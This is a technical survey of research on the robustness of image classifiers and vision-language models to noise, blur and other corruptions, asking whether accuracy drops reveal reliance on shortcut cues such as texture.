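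Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict test from 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture clearly. They score each image as 1 divided by the rank of the right class among the model's guesses, so second place scores 1/2. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 uses the two cues about equally, with a texture preference of 49% compared with 77% in the cue-conflict test. The OpenCLIP and DINOv2 encoders use shape more. But a model that can use each cue on its own may still follow only one when both are present, and the replacement doesn't measure this. The claim that ImageNet networks are "biased towards texture" is therefore safer as a statement about what they do when cues conflict than about what they can recognise.

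### Does a preference for shape protect against noise and blur?

Noise disturbs the fine pattern of a surface more than the outline of an object, so a model that relies on shape should cope with noise better. Geirhos and colleagues reported this effect in 2018. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary ImageNet together lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, even though the training included none of the test's corruptions.

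Blur was an exception. The network trained only on stylised pictures did worse than the ordinary one when a filter removed the high spatial frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it had come to rely on sharp edges. Shape cues can thus be fragile too, since an outline is hard to find once its edges are soft. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* overlooks this result when it cites Geirhos and colleagues as showing that texture bias makes models particularly sensitive to blur, a claim it uses to motivate its own blur experiment.

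Stylised pictures make texture useless, and they also make the training pictures much more varied. Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects by training ResNet-18 networks on different combinations of photographs, edge drawings and painting styles. All were about 87% accurate on clean images. The table gives their answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

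| Training pictures besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

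Training on edge drawings more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy under corruption fell slightly. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias, above only the network trained on photographs alone. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy under corruption is about 0.26, or −0.14 if one counts shape answers, as Mummadi and colleagues do. With only six networks, neither figure differs reliably from zero. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product. The edge drawings are good evidence for this, because they raised shape bias without improving robustness.

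In a larger comparison, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They also found that shape bias did not predict robustness, and that networks with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Their robustness score averages results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, so the average could hide a link between shape bias and robustness to noise or blur in particular.

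Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on pictures with the low spatial frequencies removed, which leaves only fine detail that looks like noise to people. Networks that could still recognise a few of these pictures were generally more robust to corruption, up to a point. Even the best network recognised only 9% on average, so none depended mainly on fine detail. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any use of fine detail makes a network fragile. A network that can use several kinds of evidence may have others to rely on when a corruption removes one.

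The study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues gives little support for a link between shape bias and robustness, though it is sometimes cited in this debate. They say only that losing shape bias through fine-tuning "may affect" robustness. They found that CLIP models are more robust than other classifiers on six of ten factors, but these factors are natural variations, such as an object's pose, colour or size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* wrongly describes them as types of corruption.

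Whether a model relies on coarse or fine structure may matter more for blur than whether it relies on shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this preference in two vision-language models with 1,200 images that combine the low spatial frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. LLaVA-NeXT 7B followed the low frequencies in 52.4% of its correct answers, and InternVL-Chat 1.1 did so in 34.5%. If this preference matters, blur should harm InternVL-Chat 1.1 more than LLaVA-NeXT 7B, although both models follow shape more often than texture.

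## Where in the model the damage arises and what reduces it

A vision-language model can give a wrong answer about a noisy picture because its encoder no longer produces usable features, or because the connector and language model process usable features incorrectly. The second cause is possible, because Mummadi and colleagues restored most of the accuracy their classifier lost to blur by adjusting only a few settings. If vision-language models are similar, small adjustments might recover much of their lost accuracy too.

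### Reading the answer from the encoder

To find out where information disappears, researchers train a probe, a very simple classifier, on features from one point inside the model. They usually average the features of all patches into one list h and compute a score for each possible answer k:

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets only w and b and leaves the vision-language model unchanged. If the probe correctly identifies the object in a noisy picture but the model's written answer is wrong, the information reached that point and a later part of the model failed to use it. If the probe fails, the reason is less clear, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the averaging may have removed it.

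Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the encoder's features and on the connector's output, and compared them with the model's written answers. The models had to pick the name of the central object in photographs of common things from the Pascal VOC dataset. The table shows accuracy on the clean photographs and average accuracy on copies corrupted with four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow.

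| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 96.6% → 88.2% | 94.1% → 87.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 95.8% → 89.3% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 98.6% → 95.9% | 70.0% → 69.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 95.4% | 38.0% → 38.2% |

As a check, the researchers retrained the LLaVA-NeXT probes on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to about 10%, so their success comes from the features rather than the probes' capacity to memorise.

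In LLaVA-NeXT, the loss is already present in the encoder, where the probe loses 7.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the written answers. Under Gaussian noise alone, the losses are 11.8 and 11.1 points. The connector adds less than a point of loss in all four models.

Chandhok and colleagues warn that the written answers only appear to be the most robust. BLIP-2's encoder identifies the object in 98% of clean pictures, but its written answers are right only 38% of the time, and noise can't remove information that the answers weren't using. A probe on the output of InstructBLIP's language model supports the warning, because it shows that the model often has the answer internally but doesn't put it into the right words. That probe lost 4.5 points, compared with 2.7 at the encoder, so the later parts of this model made the damage worse.

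These models date from 2024 or earlier, and naming a common object is an easy task. On clean pictures of dog breeds, a probe of LLaVA-NeXT's encoder scored 90.4%, while the model's written answers scored 31.0%. Chandhok and colleagues think the gap comes from training, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples were about dog breeds. They didn't repeat the corruption test on breeds, where the later parts of the model could introduce the most errors.

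Later parts of the model can also fail by not going back to the image. *RECAP* measured how much models attended to the image during long reasoning. When this attention rose again, blocking it lowered accuracy more than blocking it at other moments. Boosting it in failed attempts corrected some of the answers, so the image features were evidently good enough in those cases.

### How corruption changes CLIP's features

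Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, studied how corruption changes the encoder's output. CLIP represents each picture as a single list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and picks the class whose text has the most similar list. Bao and colleagues measured how far each class's average lies from the overall average (the spread between classes) and how far pictures lie from their own class average (the spread within classes). They used small pictures from 100 classes, under ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severities.

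Both spreads shrank as severity rose, so the model represented all pictures more similarly. Over the 76 conditions, including the clean one, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the spread between classes and 0.86 with the spread within classes. The 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because severity lowers both accuracy and the spread between classes, and almost any measure of damage would correlate strongly with accuracy.

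Their mathematical model gives a reason for the shrinkage. For two equally common classes and many pictures, the spread between classes approaches

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d + s²‖δ‖² + s²n)

Here μ is the part of the features that separates the classes, d measures features unrelated to the class, such as the background, and s is the severity of the corruption. The shift that the corruption causes in every picture is δ, and n measures the random changes that differ between pictures. Suppose ‖μ‖² is 10, d is 30, and ‖δ‖² + n is 40. The spread is 10/40, or 0.25, on clean pictures and 10/80, or 0.125, at s = 1. The part that separates the classes stays the same size but makes up a smaller share of the feature vector, whose length is fixed.

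Dilution alone wouldn't cause mistakes, however, because halving a picture's similarity to every class leaves the ranking the same. The answer changes only if the shift or the random part raises the score of some classes more than others. *CAMA* (2026) found a sign of this in CLIP. As Gaussian noise grew stronger, the features bunched together and the predictions concentrated on one class, much as ResNet-152 labelled noisy pictures "bottle".

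According to the formulas, random changes without a shared shift would increase the spread within classes, but Bao and colleagues found that it shrank. If every noisy picture moves in roughly the same direction, one correction could move them all back. *Mint* does something similar. It adjusts the weights in CLIP's normalisation layers while the model is in use, to spread the predicted classes apart, and needs no labels. Bao and colleagues report higher accuracy on every benchmark they tried. However, the method relies on the model's own guesses, and such methods can reduce accuracy. In the noise test in *CAMA*, an older method of this kind, TENT, was less accurate than the unadapted model at severity 2 and above.

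### One correction for every picture

In a vision-language model, a correction has to work for hundreds of visual tokens instead of one list of numbers. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections work in three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B. They used RealWorldQA, which has 765 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, and applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity.

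The correction shifts and rescales each feature x so that its average and standard deviation match those for clean pictures:

T(x) = m + (v / v′)(x − m′)

In this formula, m and v are the average and standard deviation on clean pictures, and m′ and v′ are the same values on corrupted ones. When the correction was applied to the average of a picture's tokens, it recovered most of the accuracy that a probe had lost. But it barely improved the models' own answers. Corruption lowered the three models' accuracy by 8.1 to 12.3 points, and the better version of the correction recovered between 1.0 and 1.6 points.

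Piórczyński and colleagues then trained a small neural network to make the correction, using pairs of clean and corrupted tokens from the same pictures, which nobody would have in practice. It recovered at most a quarter of the loss on new pictures. Corruption changed different tokens in nearly unrelated directions, so they shared little change that a correction could undo. Averaging the tokens cancels most of these separate changes, which explains why the probe was so much easier to repair than the model. A probe's high accuracy on corrupted pictures, as in *Response Wide Shut?*, may therefore overstate how much information is left to answer a question about one small part of the scene.

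How much the correction recovered also depended on the kind of corruption. It recovered 5.7 points on average for reduced contrast and 3.2 for defocus blur, both of which change the whole picture smoothly. For Gaussian noise, it recovered about 0.6 of the 8 to 15 points lost.

In another test, the researchers moved every token part of the way back to its clean value, and accuracy rose in proportion. They take this to mean that a perfect correction at a single layer would close the gap. This is true by construction, because a model given the exact clean features at one layer will behave from there on as it does with a clean picture. The network's failure is more informative because the network worked on one token at a time. It implies that the detail missing from a noisy token must come from elsewhere in the picture, if it can be recovered at all.

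### Repairing the features or retraining the connector

Even a good repair may fail if the connector can't use the repaired features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, varied the two separately. They attached the DINOv3 encoder to four language models through new connectors that had learned from clean pictures only. They then either inserted a recovery network, trained to turn corrupted features back into clean ones, or left it out. The connector either stayed as it was or trained further on the features it would receive, from both clean and corrupted pictures. These are the GQA scores with LLaVA 1.5, averaged over clean, moderately corrupted and heavily corrupted pictures:

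| | Original connector | Connector trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Features straight from the encoder | 58.99% | 59.74% |
| Features after the recovery network | 58.82% | 59.67% |

The recovery network made no detectable difference with the original connector (−0.17 points, interval −0.44 to 0.11). Training the connector further added 0.85 points with the recovery network (0.58 to 1.14) and 0.75 points without it (0.53 to 0.96). Across four models and nine question sets, this further training improved the score with the recovery network in 33 of 36 cases. With the further-trained connector, adding the recovery network improved the score in only 10 of the 36.

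These results don't establish that the connector was the weak point. When Zhu and colleagues trained the connector further on clean pictures only, the score still rose from 58.82% to 59.35%. More than half of the gain therefore didn't require corrupted pictures, and probably came from extra training of a connector that hadn't finished learning.

The recovery network also moved corrupted features further from their clean versions on GQA. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, fell from 0.988 to 0.894. A second network, trained on a broader set of pictures, brought features closer to the clean ones in a separate test on ImageNet, but only from 0.9829 to 0.9836. Neither network restored features well enough to be a fair test of what well-restored features could do.

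The corruptions left little damage to repair. With the original set-up, GQA accuracy was 58.3% under the strongest Gaussian noise (σ of about 0.13). Only the strongest blur, with a radius of 4 pixels, clearly lowered accuracy, to 55.3%. Further training of the connector raised this to 56.1%. That training included the same types of corruption only at milder settings, so the gain is evidence of transfer to stronger blur, not to unfamiliar corruptions.

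*Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* describes a related problem, in which a repair can bring features closer to their clean values but still leave them outside the range that the language model learned to handle. The paper addresses this by adding small trainable layers to a frozen encoder and training them to keep corrupted features within that range. Piórczyński and colleagues point out that this requires a large set of clean and corrupted pairs.

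### Training classifiers with noise

A repair can also be evidence about why the model failed, but a quick repair does not rule out a shortcut. If a model does badly on grainy pictures and recovers after training on a few hundred of them, the obvious explanation is that it lacked experience with grain and needed little training to use the right features. But the network that told stars from moons by their location would also stop relying on location after a little training on pictures with the shapes elsewhere.

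Testing the model on corruptions that were absent from the extra training is more informative. A model that has only learned what grain looks like should improve only on grain, while one that has switched to cues that generally survive damage should also improve on blur or snow.

Early classifiers trained on one distortion did not get better at handling others. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that the strength of the training noise had been part of the problem. Training with well-chosen Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from about 39% to about 49%, while its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The largest gains were on ImageNet-C's noise corruptions, but average accuracy on its other corruptions also rose.

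Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had already found that training with Gaussian noise made classifiers more robust to corruptions that mostly affect high spatial frequencies, such as noise and blur, but less robust to those that mostly affect low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast. Noise hides fine detail, so a network trained with it depends more on coarse patterns of light and dark, which blur leaves intact but fog weakens. Because robustness improves for some corruptions and worsens for others, it is hard to describe this training as simply replacing a shortcut with the intended rule.

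The same study removed the low frequencies from pictures, leaving patterns almost invisible to people. Networks trained on these pictures still classified more than half of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, so it is reasonable for a network to use fine detail on clean pictures.

### Denoising inside the language model

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues brought the idea of training with noise to vision-language models in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026). They left the pictures clean and damaged the visual tokens instead. During training, about 10% of the tokens were mixed with Gaussian noise,

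z′ = (1 − τ)z + τε

where z is the token, ε is the noise and τ is a random strength of up to 0.15. A learned placeholder replaced another 2% of the tokens. The model still had to answer the question, and an extra network had to reconstruct the encoder's clean features from the middle layer of the language model. The extra network is gone after training, so answers take no longer to produce.

Under the strongest noise, accuracy on GQA fell from 61.9% to 57.4% for the ordinary LLaVA and from 63.5% to 60.4% for the one trained this way. The second model led by 3.0 points under noise, but it already led by 1.6 points on clean images. Its drop in accuracy was therefore 1.4 points smaller, at 3.1 points instead of 4.5.

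The gains extended to every image corruption in the test, though none had appeared in training. Parikh and colleagues found that, at the highest severity, both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored better under noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions on all 11 corrupted question sets. On clean images, scores improved on 15 of 18 benchmarks for LLaVA and 17 for Qwen.

They also say that models trained this way consistently lose less accuracy under corruption, but in their results for Qwen under the strongest blur, whether this holds depends on the question set.

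| Question set | Clean: ordinary | Clean: with denoising | Blurred: ordinary | Blurred: with denoising | Points lost: ordinary | Points lost: with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 60.2% | 64.6% | 51.1% | 57.9% | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| MMBench | 83.1% | 84.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 22.9 | 22.0 |
| TextVQA | 81.8% | 83.7% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 47.9 | 47.8 |
| ChartQA | 83.0% | 85.4% | 22.7% | 24.6% | 60.3 | 60.8 |

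Training removed about a quarter of the loss on GQA, which asks about objects, but none of it on TextVQA and ChartQA, where models have to read. Blur this strong probably erases most of the small print, and no way of reading the tokens can recover it. The losses of 48 and 60 points are therefore poor evidence that the model was using the wrong cues.

The GQA result is more relevant to shortcuts because the model improved on noisy pictures without training on any, so missing experience with noise can't have been the whole problem. Parikh and colleagues also found that, on clean pictures, visual features inside the ordinary LLaVA became less useful for classification in layers 5 to 13 of the language model, and that their training prevented this. This suggests that the language model had been using visual information poorly in general, and that this caused some of the loss under corruption.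 For Qwen, the repair required training on a further 665,000 examples.

### Removing the noise first

Another approach cleans the image before the model receives it, without changing the model. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026) tests this with 18 kinds of image corruption and 18 kinds of damage to the question, such as typing errors. It trains a separate image denoiser for each kind of corruption and has a language model correct the question. Accuracy rose by up to 5.5% overall and up to 9% on some tasks.

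Much of that gain may come from the corrected questions. The paper's supplement lists the best set-up for each of five models, and only Janus-Pro and Idefics2 did best with the image denoiser included. The other three, LLaVA 1.6, InstructBLIP and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better when only the question was corrected. Gemini's accuracy on pictures with elastic distortion was especially low after denoising. Denoising left visible artefacts in pictures with elastic distortion, rain, shot noise and fog, and a model may handle the original damage better than errors introduced by a denoiser. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that a standard denoising filter made ResNet-50 perform worse on ImageNet-C overall.

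Each denoiser was trained on one kind of corruption, so these results don't show that the method would help with an unfamiliar kind. Any harm to performance on clean pictures would depend on how reliably the system detects that they need no denoising.

Restoring corrupted images has worked better for robots than for models that answer questions about pictures. Guarnizo Orjuela (2026) reports in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* that robot-control models with restored inputs kept nearly their normal success rates under severe corruption. Moving an object may need less fine detail, but the two systems also restore images differently.

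We learn little about a model's decision rule from a successful denoiser, because cleaning the picture may restore both the intended cues and any fragile superficial ones. *StableVLA* (2026) is a more useful comparison because it changes the model without adding training data. It redesigns the adapter that passes visual features to the rest of a robot-control model. The new adapter kept the features of objects grouped together under speckle noise, while those from a standard adapter were diffuse even without noise. Robustness there evidently depended on how the model filtered its features, not only on the pictures it had seen.

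### Encoders trained against attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built LLaVA models around encoders trained this way on huge collections of captioned images. Under strong attacks, these models answered 11.7% more questions correctly than models with earlier robust encoders. Applying adversarial training to a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. Malik and colleagues conclude that a LLaVA needs robust visual features before adversarial training can help it.

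These gains are against attacks, so they don't show that the models handle Gaussian noise or blur better. Malik and colleagues' own results show that the two problems differ, since strong random changes to an attacked picture disrupted the attacker's computed pattern and raised an ordinary model's accuracy from near zero to about that of the robust models. Yin and colleagues did find that adversarial training helped classifiers with noise and blur, but like training with Gaussian noise, it lowered accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast.

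It is also uncertain where in the model an attack does its damage. Malik and colleagues trace the damage mainly to the encoder. However, *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) found that attacks changed the encoder's features by similar amounts whether or not they succeeded, and that the language model then amplified or suppressed the change.

Making a model robust to attacks has often lowered its accuracy on clean pictures. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that earlier versions of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning classified 49 to 56% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 64 to 67% for the paper's own method. FARE, one of the earlier methods, also reduced the share of searches in which the right match ranked first, from 86.0% to 78.3%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. If some fragile features are informative, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, a model that learns to ignore them will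 make more mistakes on clean pictures.

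## Does a large drop in accuracy show reliance on shortcuts?

Better training and better encoders recover some of the accuracy that noise and blur take away. Whether the loss reveals how a model answers questions about clean pictures is a separate matter. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The corruption leaves intact the information that people use to answer.
2. The model's accuracy falls sharply.
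3. A model that used the same information would not fall sharply.
4. So the model relied on superficial cues.

Even if the premises are true, they show only that the model didn't use the same information as people. It may have used superficial information, or real evidence too fine for people to notice. Models do pick up details that fine. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) showed models a row of four roses, identical except for a blur at the edge of one that was too slight for people to see without close comparison, and asked them to choose one at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and in all 50 in Chinese. Other models spread their choices more widely, and some of the unevenness may come only from a bias toward certain positions in the row.

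### Where the argument comes from

Jo and Bengio (2017) give the fullest version of this argument, for image classifiers, in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. They wanted to explain why networks do so well on new photographs but fail on adversarial ones. They proposed that training and test photographs share many superficial cues, so a network can score well without learning what the objects are.

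To test this, they applied two filters to pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The filters were meant to change the statistics of the pixels while keeping the objects recognisable to people. One blurred the pictures by removing all spatial frequencies above a cutoff. On SVHN, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, it erased every pattern with a cycle shorter than about 7.5 pixels. The other removed a random tenth of the frequencies, the same tenth in every picture. Networks trained on one version of the pictures lost up to 28 points of accuracy on another, and networks trained on ordinary pictures sometimes lost 18 points or more on the blurred ones. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers hardly helped.

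This is a strong version of the argument because the filtered pictures show the same objects with the same labels. If a network had learned the shape of a 7, losing detail that people barely miss shouldn't matter much. But Jo and Bengio use example pictures, rather than measurements of people's accuracy, to support their claim that the filtered pictures are still recognisable. They also warn that comparing networks with people is unfair, since people have seen far more varied lighting, viewpoints and obstructions. This weakens the inference considerably, because that experience may be why people cope with blurred pictures.

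Training on all three versions of the pictures closed the gap in accuracy. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the networks any concepts. They may be right, but if so, a network can have no gap and still lack the concepts, so the size of the gap doesn't measure whether a network has learned them.

*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) draws a milder conclusion from the same experiment, that networks generalise partly through the meaning of a picture and partly through surface statistics. The results fit this conclusion better, because a network that starts at 95% accuracy and loses 28 points is still right 67% of the time, while guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

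### The case for applying it to vision-language models

Kang and colleagues come closest to arguing that a large drop in accuracy shows reliance on shortcuts in models that answer questions. They point out that a test on clean inputs can't distinguish stable reasoning from reliance on "cues sufficient only in intact inputs". Their benchmark, SCEval, is designed to rule out harder questions as the cause of a drop and, in most cases, to rule out images that nobody could read.

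They go further and say that the drops measure structural fragility rather than distribution shift, since noise leaves the picture in place, while deleting the picture would change the task. This doesn't follow, because a noisy frame may still differ from the frames in the training data, which is what distribution shift means.

Kang and colleagues are more careful about another result. With strong visual noise, all 14 models scored lower when the text had mild damage than when it had heavy damage. The researchers say that this contrast alone doesn't identify the mechanism. The drops in accuracy under noise don't identify the mechanism on their own either.

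A cruder version of this argument appears in a trade press article, *Medical VLMs Falter Under Common Imaging Artefacts*. It describes a model whose accuracy on chest X-rays fell by almost 40%, to 0.466, when researchers added noise. The article treats failures under weak artefacts as evidence of fragile learned cues. But a faint texture in the lung can be a visible sign of disease, so a model that loses accuracy when the texture disappears may have been using the right evidence.

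### The case against

Several studies report similar failures without attributing them to shortcuts. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested three commercial models on damaged charts but could not determine whether differences in robustness came from the models' architecture, their training data or the way they generate answers. Saxena and colleagues found large losses under glass blur, and they describe the models as spatially fragile but with a strong grasp of meaning.

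The best reason for caution about inferring shortcuts from a drop in accuracy comes from research on image backgrounds. CounterAnimals is a set of photographs of animals in either their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, or less usual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP does worse on the unusual photographs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested whether this is because CLIP recognises the animals by the background. Removing the backgrounds did not substantially shrink the gap between the two groups, and the paper concludes that backgrounds play a part but may not be the main reason why the unusual photographs are harder.

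*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticizes how the photographs in CounterAnimals were chosen. They were split into easy and hard groups by CLIP's own accuracy, so the hard group may also include animals that are easy to confuse. CLIP may mistake a jaguar for a cheetah even when it attends to the animal, and it may identify a water bird correctly because of the water. The paper concludes that neither a drop in accuracy nor high accuracy is enough to show whether a model relies on the background or the object.

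The two papers show a drop in accuracy that looked like clear evidence of a shortcut but mostly remained after the suspected cue was removed. Neither paper is about noise, but a drop caused by noise is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because noise damages the object and the background together.

### Is the evidence still in the picture?

A large drop in accuracy shows reliance on shortcuts only if people can still answer the same question about the same damaged picture. At the strongest noise level in SCEval, people's own accuracy fell by more than nine points, so part of the models' drop there may be because the noise removed information needed to answer.

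Some models can indicate that they lack evidence when a test offers that option. *Seeing without Looking* used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and mixed each photograph with random noise. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 60% when the mixture was three quarters noise. When the researchers added "unknown" as an answer, the model chose it for 81% of the noisy photographs and 1% of the clean ones. Gemma 3 12B chose it for 78% of the noisy photographs. This suggests that accuracy fell because information was missing, which a test without the "unknown" option would not have shown.

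The other five models in that test rarely or never chose "unknown" for the noisy pictures (at most 16% of the time). They may still have been unable to make out the pictures. In *Losing the Plot*, models often gave confident answers about charts so distorted that people couldn't reasonably interpret them.

A defender of the argument can reply by keeping only the questions that people still answer correctly. This is the right response, but it has to allow for the selection favouring people. It also has to test people on the whole task, because someone can recognise that a photograph shows a receipt without being able to read the total.

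### What a sharp fall depends on

Accuracy drops sharply only for some combinations of model and corruption, so the drop can't support a conclusion about vision-language models in general. GLM-5.3 with its added encoder lost no measurable accuracy at σ = 0.10, while nine other models lost about 8 points on MMBench under the mildest glass blur.

A model can also lose more accuracy than another and still be the more accurate of the two on damaged images. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions that reason through intermediate visual steps before they answer. The versions with visual steps lost 26.3% of their performance on average, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary ones, but they were more accurate in 79 of 96 comparisons on damaged images. If a larger drop meant more reliance on shortcuts, the models that answered more questions correctly,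 even on damaged images, would usually be the ones that relied on shortcuts more.

The size of the drop also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad benchmarks contain many questions whose answers hardly change under any corruption. If only a fifth of the questions depend on fine detail, and accuracy falls by 40 points on those and stays the same on the rest, overall accuracy falls by 8 points. A benchmark with twice the share of such questions would show a 16-point drop for the same model.

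### A model with two cues

The most doubtful premise is that a model using the right information would keep its accuracy. A small calculation shows how it can fail. Suppose a model has to tell two kinds of animal apart, coded y = +1 and y = −1, and measures two cues. The shape cue has an average of y and the texture cue an average of 2y. Each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The model computes

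score = shape + 2 × texture

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. These weights are the best possible for clean pictures, because the best weight for an independent cue is proportional to its average divided by its variance.

For an animal of the first kind, the score averages 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 2² × 1²) = √5, or 2.24. The model is right when the score is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(5/2.24) = 98.7%, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

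If noise raises the standard deviation of the texture cue to 4 and leaves the shape cue unchanged, the score still averages 5, but its standard deviation becomes √(1 + 4 × 16) = 8.06, and accuracy falls to Φ(5/8.06) = 73%. The table compares this rule with others.

| Rule | Clean pictures | Noisy pictures | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape + 2 × texture | 98.7% | 73.2% | 25.5 |
| Texture alone | 97.7% | 69.1% | 28.6 |
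| Shape alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| Best weights for each condition | 98.7% | 86.8% | 11.9 |

The model used the shape cue throughout, but it did worse than it would have with shape alone because it kept weighting texture as if the images were clean. With noise, the best rule gives shape eight times the weight of texture. Even that rule loses 11.9 points of accuracy, because noise removes information that can't be recovered from these two cues. The remaining 13.6 points of the model's loss come from weighting the two cues wrongly.

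A model that ignores shape altogether would lose 28.6 points, only about 3 more. On 500 questions the standard error of each drop would be about 2 points, so the test could easily fail to tell a model that uses shape from one that has never learned it. Making every surface plain grey, so that texture contributes exactly zero, would separate them at once. The model with both cues would be right 84% of the time and the texture-only model would be guessing. (In practice, plain grey animals might confuse a model for reasons of their own.)

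Relying too much on texture can fairly be called a shortcut, since the rule works on familiar pictures and fails on others. But the rule in this example is the best one available for clean pictures, and the texture may be a real feature of the object, such as a zebra's stripes. If "shortcut" covers every rule tuned to clean pictures, a large drop in accuracy may well reveal one without implying that the model ignored what the picture shows.

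### Do real models adjust their weights?

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, fitted a similar rule to four small vision-language models. The two cues were a picture and a passage of text that supported different answers, in 2,765 examples. They blurred the picture, replaced words in the passage, and modelled the preference for the text's answer as

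preference = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

where π₀ is the model's leaning when it has only the question, e_T and e_V are the evidence it gets from the text alone and the picture alone, and β_T and β_V are fixed weights. All the terms are logarithms of odds, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the odds, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence.

They set the weights using cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted the cases with both damaged. The rule explained 80 to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse. The weights also stayed almost the same when they used black blocks instead of blur and less relevant passages instead of scrambled ones.

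So these models relied less on a blurred picture because they extracted weaker evidence from it, with no change in the weights. That is better than the two-cue calculation, where the noisy texture keeps its full influence. But these models were weighing a picture against a text, and no one has tested whether a model does the same with shape and texture inside one picture.

In the experiment, a mild blur of 2 pixels on scanned documents was also enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the answer in the picture to the one in the text. This happened because the blur had removed the small print, and with it most of the evidence in the picture. It doesn't show that the model gave the picture little weight, since its fitted weight on the text was only about two thirds of its weight on the picture.

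### Intact evidence and unfamiliar pixels

Models can change their answers even when an image keeps all its visual evidence. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and moved the strip that fell off one edge to the opposite edge, so no pixels were lost. GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of the shifted pictures, and 19% of the original images had at least one shift that changed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as unstable. In one example, moving a picture by two pixels made Qwen2.5-VL-7B switch from "yes" to "no" when asked whether it showed two monarch butterflies. The probability of "yes" varied widely from one shift to the next, so the switch wasn't merely a small change between two almost equally likely answers.

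A shift leaves shape, texture and background unchanged, so reliance on any of them can't explain why the answer changed. The way the model divides the image into patches may explain it. In Qwen2.5-VL, a shift of two pixels changes the contents of every 14-pixel patch, so the encoder receives different numbers for the same butterflies. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a fundamental fragility. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reaches a similar view with Qwen3-VL-2B, which changed its answer for about 16 to 17% of images after small shifts or changes to the border. Because these edits don't change what the image means, the paper attributes the changed answers to the model's internal representation.

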